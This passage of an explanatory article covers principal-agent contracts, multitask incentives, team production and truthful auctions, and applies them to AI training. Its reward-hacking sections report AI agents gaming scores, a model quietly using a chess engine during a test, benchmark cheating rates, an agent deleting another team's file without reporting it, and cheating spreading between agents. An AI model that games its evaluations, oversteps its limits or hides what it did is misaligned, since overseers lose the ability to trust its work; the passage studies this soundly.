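The list of actions can also be too long to check one by one. An agent that decides separately whether to do each of 20 jobs has over a million possible actions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review, covers this case for contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the result. An efficient algorithm can find the best share when the jobs satisfy a condition called gross substitutes. If they satisfy only the weaker condition that each extra job adds less to the result the more jobs the agent already does, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

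### What limited liability costs

In the bonus example, the agent's gain of 10 is called a limited-liability rent. It arises because an agent that shirks still succeeds four times in ten. With a bonus of 25, shirking is worth 0.4 × 25 = 10 to the agent, so working must be worth at least as much. If shirking never succeeded, a bonus of 12.5 would be enough, with an expected payment of 10 and no rent.

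The rent is a transfer, so paying it wastes nothing. With a cost of 10, the controller gets 60 instead of the 70 it would get with an obedient agent, and the agent receives the other 10. Value is lost when the controller changes its plan to avoid paying rent. With a cost of 21, it gets 40 instead of the 59 it would get with an obedient agent, and nobody receives the other 19.

If the controller could fine the agent, it could recover all of this. It could pay 31.5 for success and charge 21 for failure. The gap is still 52.5, so the agent still works, but the average payment is now 0.8 × 31.5 − 0.2 × 21 = 21, which just covers the agent's cost. Equivalently, the agent could buy the project from the controller for 59 and keep whatever it produces. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, call this solution unsatisfying, since a salesperson doesn't typically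 buy the company from its owner. An agent without 59 can't buy the project, and the sale also leaves the agent with all the risk.

### What risk aversion costs

Many agents dislike risk, so they value a payment that depends on luck at less than its average, and the controller has to make up the difference. This loss occurs even when limited liability does not constrain payments.

Suppose an agent values a payment w at √w, so each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before. Working lowers this value by 1, and the agent could get a value of 3 elsewhere. The probabilities of success are still 0.8 and 0.4. If the controller could see the agent work, it would pay a flat wage of 16, because √16 − 1 = 3.

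When the action is hidden, a flat wage gives the agent no reason to work. Let u be the value to the agent of the payment for success and v the value of the payment for failure. The two constraints become

0.4(u − v) = 1 and 0.8u + 0.2v − 1 = 3

so u = 4.5 and v = 2. The payments are the squares of these numbers, 20.25 and 4, and their average is 17. The controller pays 1 more than it would for an action it could see, and the agent still gets only 3, so the extra 1 goes entirely on compensation for risk. Unlike a rent, this is a loss to the two parties together, even if the agent works as hard as before. The calculation also shows how Hart and Grossman handle such agents. With the values u and v as the unknowns, the constraints are linear and the cost is convex, so the program remains easy to solve.

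In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) lists three cases in which a controller that can punish the agent can do as well as if it saw the action. In the first, the outcome involves no luck. In the second, the agent is risk neutral, as in the sale for 59. In the third, shirking sometimes produces a result that the required effort never could. For example, output might equal effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the required effort is 5, an output of 4.8 proves that the agent shirked. The controller can therefore pay a flat wage and threaten a severe penalty for any output below 5, which puts no risk on an agent that makes the required effort.

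Mirrlees found that almost the same scheme works when output follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. No level of output proves shirking, but extremely low output is overwhelming evidence of it, so the controller can penalize only that. As the penalty becomes rarer and harsher, the controller gets closer to what it would achieve with an obedient agent. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires unlimited penalties and assumes that the agent can only shift its average output.

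### Which signals are worth paying for

A controller may have evidence besides the outcome, such as an activity log, an inspection report or the results of similar agents. Holmström and Shavell showed in 1979 that adding such a signal to the contract is valuable if and only if the signal carries information about the agent's action that the outcome doesn't already provide. This result is known as the informativeness principle.

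The reason lies in the shape of the best contract for a risk-averse agent. If the agent chooses between working and shirking, the best payment s(x) for an outcome x satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of the outcome if the agent works and if it shirks. The constants λ and μ come from the participation and incentive constraints, and u′ is how much the agent values a little more money. Since u′ falls as pay rises, the left-hand side rises with pay. The agent therefore gets more than a flat wage for outcomes that are more likely under work, and less for outcomes that are more likely under shirking. In the square-root example, λ is 8 and μ is 2, and λ alone would give the flat wage of 16.

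The payment rule resembles a statistical test of whether the agent worked, even though the controller already knows that the contract will make it work. Payments must still follow the evidence because the agent compares what it would receive if it worked with what it would receive if it didn't. The best payment depends on a second signal exactly when that signal changes the ratio f_L/f_H, since using it otherwise would only add risk.

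Suppose the controller in the earlier example, with a risk-neutral agent whose cost is 10, also has a log. The log looks good with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.3 if it shirks, independently of whether the project succeeds. The controller pays a bonus only if the project succeeds and the log looks good. The probability of both is 0.72 if the agent works and 0.12 if it shirks, so the bonus has to be 10/0.6, or about 16.7. The expected payment falls from 20 to 12, and the rent from 10 to 2. If the agent's cost were 21, the controller would keep 54.8 when the agent worked, so with the log it would no longer have a reason to accept shirking.

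Rare but conclusive checks can do even better. Suppose the controller inspects one job in ten and can tell for certain whether the agent worked. It can pay the agent 100 if an inspection shows that it worked, and nothing otherwise. An agent that works then expects to receive 10, which equals its cost, and it earns no rent because it would be paid nothing if it shirked. This relies on the agent being risk-neutral, since its pay depends on whether it happens to be inspected.

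Some signals are useless for setting payments even though the controller cares about what they measure. Holmström considers a driver whose care affects the chance of an accident but not the damage once one happens. An accident is evidence of carelessness, but the size of the damage adds no further evidence, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the driver a fixed amount for any accident and cover all the remaining damage. In another example, a repairman maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. Finding out which part failed is useful, and the best contract pays him more if the part outside his control failed.

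Other agents' results can be useful for the same reason. If every salesperson in a region does badly in the same month, the cause is probably the market. A controller that pays salespeople for their performance relative to colleagues removes some of the risk each one bears. Relative pay can do harm when the agents need to cooperate.

Even a very noisy signal is useful if the controller ties a small amount of pay to it. The gain in incentives is proportional to that amount, while the loss from the added risk is proportional to its square, so some small amount always helps. Holmström concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides.

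The informativeness principle ignores the cost of collecting a signal and doesn't say how much the signal is worth, which may be very little. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) finds that the gains from greater precision fall towards zero as the agency problem becomes weaker. This could explain why some employers don't remove luck from pay. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that researchers have judged chief executives' pay by checking whether their contracts omit informative signals. If some of those signals are worth less than they cost to use, omitting them doesn't show that a contract is bad.

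Holmström's proof also relies on the shortcut that Mirrlees criticised, and it assumes that the agent is risk-averse. If the agent is instead risk-neutral, has limited liability and chooses between two actions, the controller pays only for the strongest piece of evidence of work. A signal that doesn't strengthen that evidence is then useless, even if it is informative about other outcomes.

### Linear contracts

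The best contract can pay the agent less for better outcomes. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, six outcomes are worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to the controller, and the agent has four actions. The best contract pays about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0 for these outcomes. The agent gets the most for the third-best outcome and nothing for the best one, because the best one only occurs if the agent takes a more expensive action than the controller wants to pay for. A salesperson on such a contract would hide or cancel orders to earn more. Calculating the payments also requires knowing every probability exactly, and small errors in the probabilities can change the payments a lot.

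A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the outcome's value. It is easy to explain, always pays more for a better outcome, and is harder to game than a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström describes a salesperson who is far from the monthly target with a few days left and so pushes sales into the next month. Someone who has already reached the target may do the same. With a constant commission, one more sale is worth the same to the salesperson on any day. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under particular assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, a linear contract is the best possible contract when the agent can watch its own progress and adjust its effort.

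The best share in that model balances effort against risk:

α = 1/(1 + ρσ²c″)

where ρ is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in measured performance, and c″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. With no noise or no risk aversion, α is 1 and the agent keeps everything it adds. If effort e costs e²/2, so that c″ is 1, and ρσ² is also 1, then α is 1/2. The agent then puts in half the effort of an obedient agent on a flat wage, and the two parties together gain half as much. Half of the shortfall comes from the missing effort and half from the risk.

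Linear contracts cannot concentrate pay on the outcomes that best indicate which action the agent took. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the controller gets 3 under the best linear contract and 3.5 under the best contract of any kind. In the bonus example, the controller loses nothing by using a linear contract, because failure is worth nothing and a bonus of 25 for a success worth 100 is the same as a 25 per cent share.

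But suppose that shirking always produces 1 and working always produces 3, at a cost of 4/3 to the agent. Paying the agent 4/3 only for the better outcome gets it to work and leaves the controller with 5/3. A linear contract has to give the agent two thirds of all output to get it to work, including two thirds of the 1 that it would have produced anyway. That leaves the controller with 1, the same as if it paid nothing.

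Dütting and colleagues prove bounds on this loss. With n actions, the best linear contract earns the controller at least 1/n of what the best contract earns, and in the worst case only that much. The ratio of the best contract's earnings to the best linear contract's grows at most with the logarithm of the spread between the highest and lowest expected outcomes, or between the highest and lowest costs. Linear contracts are therefore far from optimal only when there are many actions and both spreads are very large.

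But the same paper shows that a linear contract gives the controller the highest guaranteed payoff when the controller knows the cost and average result of each action but not the probabilities behind the averages. A related guarantee holds when the agent may have actions that the controller doesn't know about.

### Field studies of pay

The model predicts that people will work harder when pay depends on results. Lazear (1996) tested this in *Performance Pay and Productivity* at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to about 20 dollars per window installed, with a guarantee of about 11 dollars an hour. Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months, so he could compare many installers' output under both systems.

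Output per worker rose by 36 per cent. The same person installed 20 per cent more windows after the change, and much of the remaining gain came from productive installers becoming more likely to stay. A given worker's pay rose by 9.6 per cent, about half of the gain in that worker's productivity. The published version, Lazear (2000), reports an overall increase in output of 44 per cent and a rise in profits. The 36 per cent figure comes from a difference of 0.36 in the logarithm of output, which corresponds to an increase of about 43 per cent, and this may explain much of the gap between the two figures.

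The study supports the assumptions that effort responds to payment and that the contract affects who takes the job. It is weaker evidence about hidden actions, because the company's computers counted every window. Faulty work also showed up quickly as broken windscreens, which the shop responsible had to replace without pay. The result may not carry over to jobs such as teaching, where only part of the work is measured. Safelite didn't choose at random which workers switched first, although Lazear's comparison of each worker with his own earlier output removes fixed differences between workers.

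An employer can see that an employee is absent, but often can't tell whether the employee is really ill. In *When Bonuses Backfire*, Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2023) tested rewards for attendance in a randomised experiment with 346 apprentices in 232 stores of a German supermarket chain. For a year, some stores offered 60 euros for every three months of perfect attendance, up to 240 euros. Others offered an extra day of holiday instead, and a third group offered nothing.

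The monetary bonus increased absence by about 50 per cent, or more than five days per apprentice per year. The holiday bonus had no clear effect. The standard model can explain why a bonus that is too small would fail to reduce absence, but not why a bonus would increase it. In that model, even an apprentice who has already missed a day and lost that month's credit has at least as much reason to come in as one who was never offered a bonus.

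Alfitian and colleagues suggest that the bonus changed how the apprentices saw absence. By offering money for attendance, the employer implied that coming to work every day was more than it could normally expect. In a later survey, apprentices who had been offered money reported less guilt about staying away when they weren't ill. Only about 30 per cent answered, but other results fit the explanation. The most recently hired apprentices, who knew least about what was normal in the job, drove the effect, and absence stayed higher after the bonus ended.

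This contradicts the assumption that the cost of an action, c(i), stays the same whatever contract the controller offers. If the agent learns something about the job from the offer, a controller that calculates the payment from the old costs can get the opposite of the behaviour it is paying for. Such failures seem to be the exception in workplaces. Alfitian and colleagues cite many field studies in which performance pay worked, including one in India where an attendance bonus considerably reduced teachers' absence. Those teachers were already absent about 35 per cent of the time, so the bonus could hardly have made absence seem more acceptable.

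## What happens when work is only partly measured or credit is shared?

The single-task contract pays for one result, but most jobs have several parts, and a controller can usually measure some of them much better than others. If it pays more for the measured part, the agent may shift effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this to explain why so many workers get a fixed wage even when employers can measure output well and workers respond strongly to pay.

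### Two tasks and one measure

One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The builder divides the day between t₁ hours of careful work and t₂ hours of keeping to the schedule, and the homeowner can measure only the second. Suppose a day of t₁ + t₂ hours costs the builder (t₁ + t₂ − 8)²/2, so a builder on a fixed wage would choose to work 8 hours. The day's work is worth 10√(t₁t₂) to the homeowner, so it is worth nothing if the builder neglects either part completely.

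On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and follows the homeowner's instruction to spend 4 hours on each. The work is worth 40. If the homeowner adds a bonus of 2 for every hour spent on the schedule, careful work still earns nothing extra, so the builder stops doing it. The builder also works 10 hours instead of 8, because the bonus makes up for the extra time, but the day's work is worth nothing.

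Even a one-cent bonus would end the careful work. The best linear contract in this model is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can measure progress perfectly.

Tasks rarely compete as completely as this. Let B₁ and B₂ be the values to the controller of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and let k be the effort that the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one. If the measure contains no noise, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

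α = B₁ − kB₂

Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 30 to a school, an hour of creative teaching is worth 40, and a teacher cuts creative teaching by half an hour for each hour she adds to tested skills. The school should then pay 30 − ½ × 40 = 10 for each added hour, a third of what it would pay if testing were her only task. If creative teaching were worth 60, the best bonus would be zero. At 80 it would be negative, but that would reward lower test scores, which a teacher can produce without any effort, so in practice the school would pay no bonus. Noise in the scores and the teacher's dislike of risk bring a positive bonus closer to zero, as they do with one task. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, so that she does more creative teaching when she spends more time on tested skills, the school should pay more than 30.

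The result depends on the teacher doing some creative teaching without a bonus. Single-task models usually assume, harmlessly, that nobody works without incentive pay. If that were true here, the teacher would have no creative teaching to cut, so the school would lose nothing by paying for test scores.

A controller can also change which tasks and activities a job includes. Holmström and Milgrom find that it should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. It can also forbid activities that compete with the work. A salesperson on commission can run personal errands in office hours without much harm to the firm, because the commission already gives them a reason to sell. An official on a fixed wage has no such incentive and needs stricter rules.

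The evidence for the model is suggestive. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. They also compare fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90 per cent of sales, with managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants, who typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own their restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to look after it. These patterns fit the theory, but other explanations may fit too. For example, Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners may leave penalties for delay out of contracts because they keep changing the design.

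### Reward hacking

The equivalent problem in a trained agent is reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat such failures as multitask problems that the designer has mistaken for single tasks. A robot that fetches coffee must also avoid hurting anyone on the way. A self-driving car has to arrive quickly and let other drivers merge, but only speed is easy to reward. They suggest that designers may have to reward speed less than they could, or leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

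But a weak reward works only if the agent does something useful without it. An agent that starts with a random policy learns nothing from a reward of zero. A language model already behaves usefully because of earlier training, and developers usually limit how much further training can change that behavior. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that capping the reward at B also limits this divergence to an amount proportional to B/β.

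The same paper shows that a weak reward can also be a mistake. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as the reward and β equal to 1, the trained model still gives the neutral answer only 23 per cent of the time. With rewards of 0 and 3, it does so 69 per cent of the time, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69. Exaggerating the reward helps here because the higher reward goes to the answer the user prefers. If it went to the other answer, exaggerating it would lower the user's average value.

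### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no patch can fully remove the problem. They make five assumptions:

1. The quality of the work has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The evaluation influences what the agent does.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

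They also assume that the agent behaves as if it weighted each dimension. A dimension worth w to the controller has weight λr + (1 − λ)w if it earns r in the evaluation, and (1 − λ)w if the evaluation ignores it. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the score drives, and the rest follows the controller's real objective.

The first proposition is that the agent puts too little effort into every dimension that the evaluation ignores. Those dimensions have the lowest weight relative to their true value, and because total effort is fixed, the agent shifts effort from them to the scored dimensions. The controller then gets less than it could, provided the best plan would have put some effort into every dimension.

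Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, with w = 1 for both, but the evaluation covers only one of them, with r = 1. The agent has 10 units of effort, and e units produce a quality of √e. Total quality is highest, at 4.47, when the agent puts 5 units into each dimension. If λ is 1/2, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the agent splits its effort 8 to 2 and total quality falls to 4.24, a loss of 5 per cent. If λ is 0.9, the split is 9.9 to 0.1 and the loss is 23 per cent. The proposition establishes that there is a loss but doesn't give a minimum size for it.

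Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the controller's, which developers could estimate before releasing a model. They claim that a scored dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This doesn't follow, because with a fixed amount of effort only relative weights matter. If r in the example is 0.5 and λ is 1/2, the scored dimension has an index of 0.75, but it still gets 6.9 units of effort instead of 5. The index is more useful for comparing dimensions. For instance, if human raters overvalue pleasing answers and undervalue accurate ones, it correctly suggests that training will favour flattery over accuracy.

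The second proposition concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation team that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

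Their model doesn't imply their conclusion that reward hacking then gets worse without limit. In the earlier example with λ = 1/2, adding 98 unscored dimensions, each as valuable as the others, reduces coverage from one half to one hundredth and the loss from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An evaluation that covers very little also steers very little of the agent's effort, unless it attaches a much larger reward to what it does cover.

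Giving a single score to the agent's whole run might avoid the counting problem. Such a score can depend on every dimension, as the reward in a team game does, although Wang and Huang argue that it covers only one. The score distorts the agent's effort when it leaves out a dimension or gives it the wrong weight.

Their model also doesn't cover an agent that interferes with the evaluation. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that above some level of capability an agent would gain by making its work harder to evaluate, and that the controller could then do worse with a more capable agent.

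### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would specify the agent's pay for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can't write one. Nobody can foresee everything, each extra clause takes time to write, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, to fill when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers overlook side effects, stop adding terms when engineering becomes too expensive, and can't reward a quality that no known method can teach. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where translating human values into a reward is a further difficulty.

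Human contracts work despite their gaps because other institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. Neither contract mentions a vase that later appears in the way. The robot knocks it over because going around it earns nothing. The person walks around it because, if she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. The law and social norms have in effect added a term to her contract, and both sides knew when they signed that they would do so.

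Adding a penalty for broken vases to the robot's reward would fix only this case. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but it may still be wrong if the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should build systems that can work out what a community's norms require in a new situation, since a fixed list of norms would be as incomplete as the contract. A language model trained on human writing could probably say that it shouldn't break the vase. That knowledge helps less if its training reward depends only on the boxes, because the training doesn't penalise it for ignoring what it knows.

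They also propose a version of selling the project to the agent, in which the designer rewards it for the wider results of its work. A program that labels photographs on a social network could earn part of its reward from the network's growth, advertising revenue or press coverage. An offensive label would hurt all of these even if nobody had thought to forbid it. However, as in a team game, the program would learn very slowly which of its actions had done damage.

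*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives an example of a missing term. OpenAI's model Astra was asked to play chess against a strong program as a test of its ability, and in all 20 attempts it used a chess engine available on the computer. When Hoang added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of 5 attempts. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. It suggests that some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. However, Astra never mentioned the engine in its final answers, as one would expect if it were trying to hide that it had used it.

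### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

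| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Four models with publicly available weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so small differences in rank are unreliable, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

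Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test, and also on how cheating is detected. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* finds that simple changes to secure the test environment reduce cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, without making the agents less successful at their tasks. But models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, as the multitask model would predict, since a shortcut becomes more attractive when honest work takes more effort. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to search records of agents' actions for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

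One agent's rate of cheating may also be a poor guide to a group's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Agents that had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none). A controller that catches a cheat may therefore also need to keep other agents from seeing it.

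### Why sharing the output fails

A controller may measure a team's output perfectly and still not know who produced it. Suppose two agents share their output equally. Each can work or shirk, and working adds 10 to the output but takes effort equivalent to 6 units of output. If both work, they produce 20 and each gains 10 − 6 = 4. But each agent receives only 5 of the 10 that its own work adds, which is less than the 6 it spends in effort, so both shirk and get nothing.

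An unequal split doesn't help, and neither does one that changes with output. Let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be the two agents' pay when total output is x, and suppose they always add up to x. If both agents are to work, neither can gain by shirking alone, which would reduce output to 10:

s₁(20) − 6 ≥ s₁(10) and s₂(20) − 6 ≥ s₂(10)

Adding the two conditions gives 20 − 12 ≥ 10, which is false.

Sharing can succeed when effort costs an agent less than its share of the extra output. If effort cost 4 instead of 6, an equal split would work for two agents, but not for ten, who would each receive only 1 of the extra 10. Sharing can also succeed when the output reveals who shirked. If one agent adds 10 and the other adds 9, an output of 10 means the second agent shirked, and the rule can give everything to the first.

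In 1982 Holmström proved that neither exception is available when agents can adjust their effort smoothly. The argument has three steps:

1. At the best level of effort, the last bit of effort costs an agent as much as it adds to output. An agent that slacks off slightly, so that output falls by a small amount ε, therefore saves about ε.
2. To stop this, the rule must cut that agent's pay by about ε. It depends only on total output, so it can't tell which agent slacked off, and it must cut every agent's pay by about ε.
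3. With n agents, total pay must therefore fall by about nε. But output has fallen by only ε, and the rule pays out exactly the output. With two or more agents, this is impossible.

The result applies to outside agents, whose pay comes out of a limited budget. A controller that writes its agents' rewards can credit each agent with the full 20, since those rewards are only numbers and don't have to add up to the output. Difference rewards also rely on this.

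### An outsider who keeps the shortfall

Holmström's remedy was to bring in an outsider who does none of the work. In the example, the outsider pays each agent 10 if output reaches 20, and otherwise pays nothing and keeps the output. If the other agent works, an agent gains 4 by working and 0 by shirking, so both agents working is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the agents receive the whole output and the outsider never has to withhold pay. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are separate from the workers. Without an outsider, the agents could promise one another to destroy the output if it fell short of 20, but once it had been produced they would prefer to share it.

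The scheme has a second, bad equilibrium. If one agent expects the other to shirk, working would cost it 6 and raise output only to 10, which earns it nothing, so it shirks as well. The outsider can remove this equilibrium by paying each agent the total output minus 10. Working then raises an agent's pay by 10, whatever the other does. But if both shirk, each owes the outsider 10, which limited liability rules out.

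The outsider also profits when the team fails. Under the original scheme, it could secretly offer one agent 5 to shirk. That agent would get 5 instead of 4, and the outsider would keep the other 5 of the team's output of 10. The other agent would work without pay. A platform that hires teams of other companies' agents would have the same incentive if it could keep their partial work without paying.

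Luck creates a further problem. Suppose each agent's work adds 10 only 70 per cent of the time. The work is still worthwhile, because it adds 7 on average and costs 6. But both agents succeed only 49 per cent of the time, so a promised payment of 10 is worth only 4.9 to each of them, which is too little to make them work. The outsider would have to promise each at least 12.25. It would then owe at least 24.5 when the output was 20, so it would need money of its own, which it could recover over many projects from the ones that fall short. If the controller could see each agent's contribution, it could get both to work without needing extra money by paying 8.6 for each success, which on average just covers the cost of working.

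## How can a controller get agents to reveal what only they know?

A controller can calculate the cheapest contract only if it knows what the work costs the agent, and often only the agent knows that. Suppose a warehouse wants to hire whichever of three robots can do a job at the lowest cost. The robots belong to different companies, the job would cost them 4, 7 and 9, and each company knows only its own cost. If the warehouse asks for the costs and pays the winner whatever it reported, each company has a reason to exaggerate.

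Mechanism design reverses the usual analysis of a game, which starts from the rules and predicts what the players will do. The controller decides which outcome it wants for every combination of costs or preferences the agents might have, then looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce that outcome. Economists call an agent's private information, such as its costs or preferences, its type.

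### The revelation principle

A controller could choose among endless mechanisms, such as auctions with several rounds, negotiations or votes. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which each agent simply reports its type. If agents reach some outcome in an equilibrium of any mechanism, then some direct mechanism gives the same outcome in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof:

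1. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t).
2. Build a direct mechanism in which the agent reports a type and the controller works out the message for it. A report of t′ then has the same result as the message m(t′) had before.
3. If an agent of type t could gain by reporting t′, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t). But then m(t) would not have been its equilibrium choice.

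For example, suppose the warehouse gives the job to the company that asks for the least and pays it that amount. If each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, then in equilibrium a company with cost c asks for c + (10 − c)/3, so the company whose robot has a cost of 4 asks for 6. In the direct version, the company reports 4 and the warehouse's program turns this into a request for 6. The company has no reason to lie, because the program already adds the amount that is best for the company.

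The revelation principle is mainly useful for proofs. To show that no mechanism can achieve something, it is enough to show that no truthful direct mechanism can. In practice, other mechanisms may still be better. Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that an auction with several rounds can require much less communication and computation. The principle guarantees only that truth-telling is an equilibrium, and the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

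### An auction for a task

The warehouse can avoid the exaggeration altogether. It gives the job to the company with the lowest report and pays it the second-lowest report. If all three companies tell the truth, the robot with a cost of 4 does the job for 7 and gains 3. None of them can do better by lying:

- The winner still receives 7 if it reports anything below 7. If it reports more than 7, it loses the job and the gain of 3.
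- The company with a cost of 7 gets nothing unless it reports less than 4. It would then receive 4 for a job that costs it 7, and lose 3.
- The company with a cost of 9 would lose 5 in the same way.

The argument works for any costs, because a company's report decides only whether it wins, while the other reports set the price. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others report. A company doesn't need to know anything about its rivals or even assume they are rational. It does need to trust the warehouse to follow the rules and to know its own cost, which a program that can't judge its own abilities may not know. If the winner is instead paid what it asks for, a company also needs to know how many rivals it has and how their costs are distributed, and to expect them to do the same calculation.

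The truthful auction costs the warehouse 7 here and the other one would have cost 6, but on average both cost 5. This is an instance of a theorem Roger Myerson proved in 1981. If bidders are risk neutral and their types are independent, all auctions with the same winner cost the same on average, provided that a bidder with the worst possible type expects to gain nothing.

### Groves and VCG payments

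William Vickrey described the second-price rule in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other decisions in the early 1970s. Let vᵢ(a) be the value of decision a to agent i, which is negative if the decision costs it something, and let c(a) be the controller's own value for a. The global objective is

G(a) = c(a) + Σ vᵢ(a)

Each agent reports a value rᵢ(a) for every decision, and the controller chooses the decision a* that maximises G according to the reports. It then pays agent i

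tᵢ = c(a*) + Σ rⱼ(a*) − hᵢ

where the sum covers all the other agents, and hᵢ may depend on their reports but not on agent i's own. Adding the agent's own value gives its payoff:

vᵢ(a*) + tᵢ = [c(a*) + vᵢ(a*) + Σ rⱼ(a*)] − hᵢ

The part in brackets is the global objective, calculated from the agent's true value and the others' reports. The agent can't affect hᵢ. If it reports truthfully, the controller chooses the decision that maximizes this objective, so no lie can do better. A difference reward uses the same subtraction, but to help an agent learn.

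In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, hᵢ is usually the highest value that the controller and the other agents could have obtained without agent i. Each agent's payoff then equals what its presence adds to the total. If the job is worth 10 to the warehouse, the best result without the winner is 10 − 7 = 3, so the winner receives 10 − 3 = 7, as before.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items, which could be two hours on a shared machine. The first company values the morning hour at 6, and the second values the afternoon hour at 5. The third values the two hours together at 9 but has no use for only one. The best decision gives the first two companies the hours they want, for a total value of 11. Without the first company, the others could have had a total of 9 instead of 5, so the first company pays the difference of 4. The second pays 9 − 6 = 3, and the third pays nothing.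 The first company gains 6 − 4 = 2, which is also the amount its presence adds to the total value, raising it from 9 to 11.

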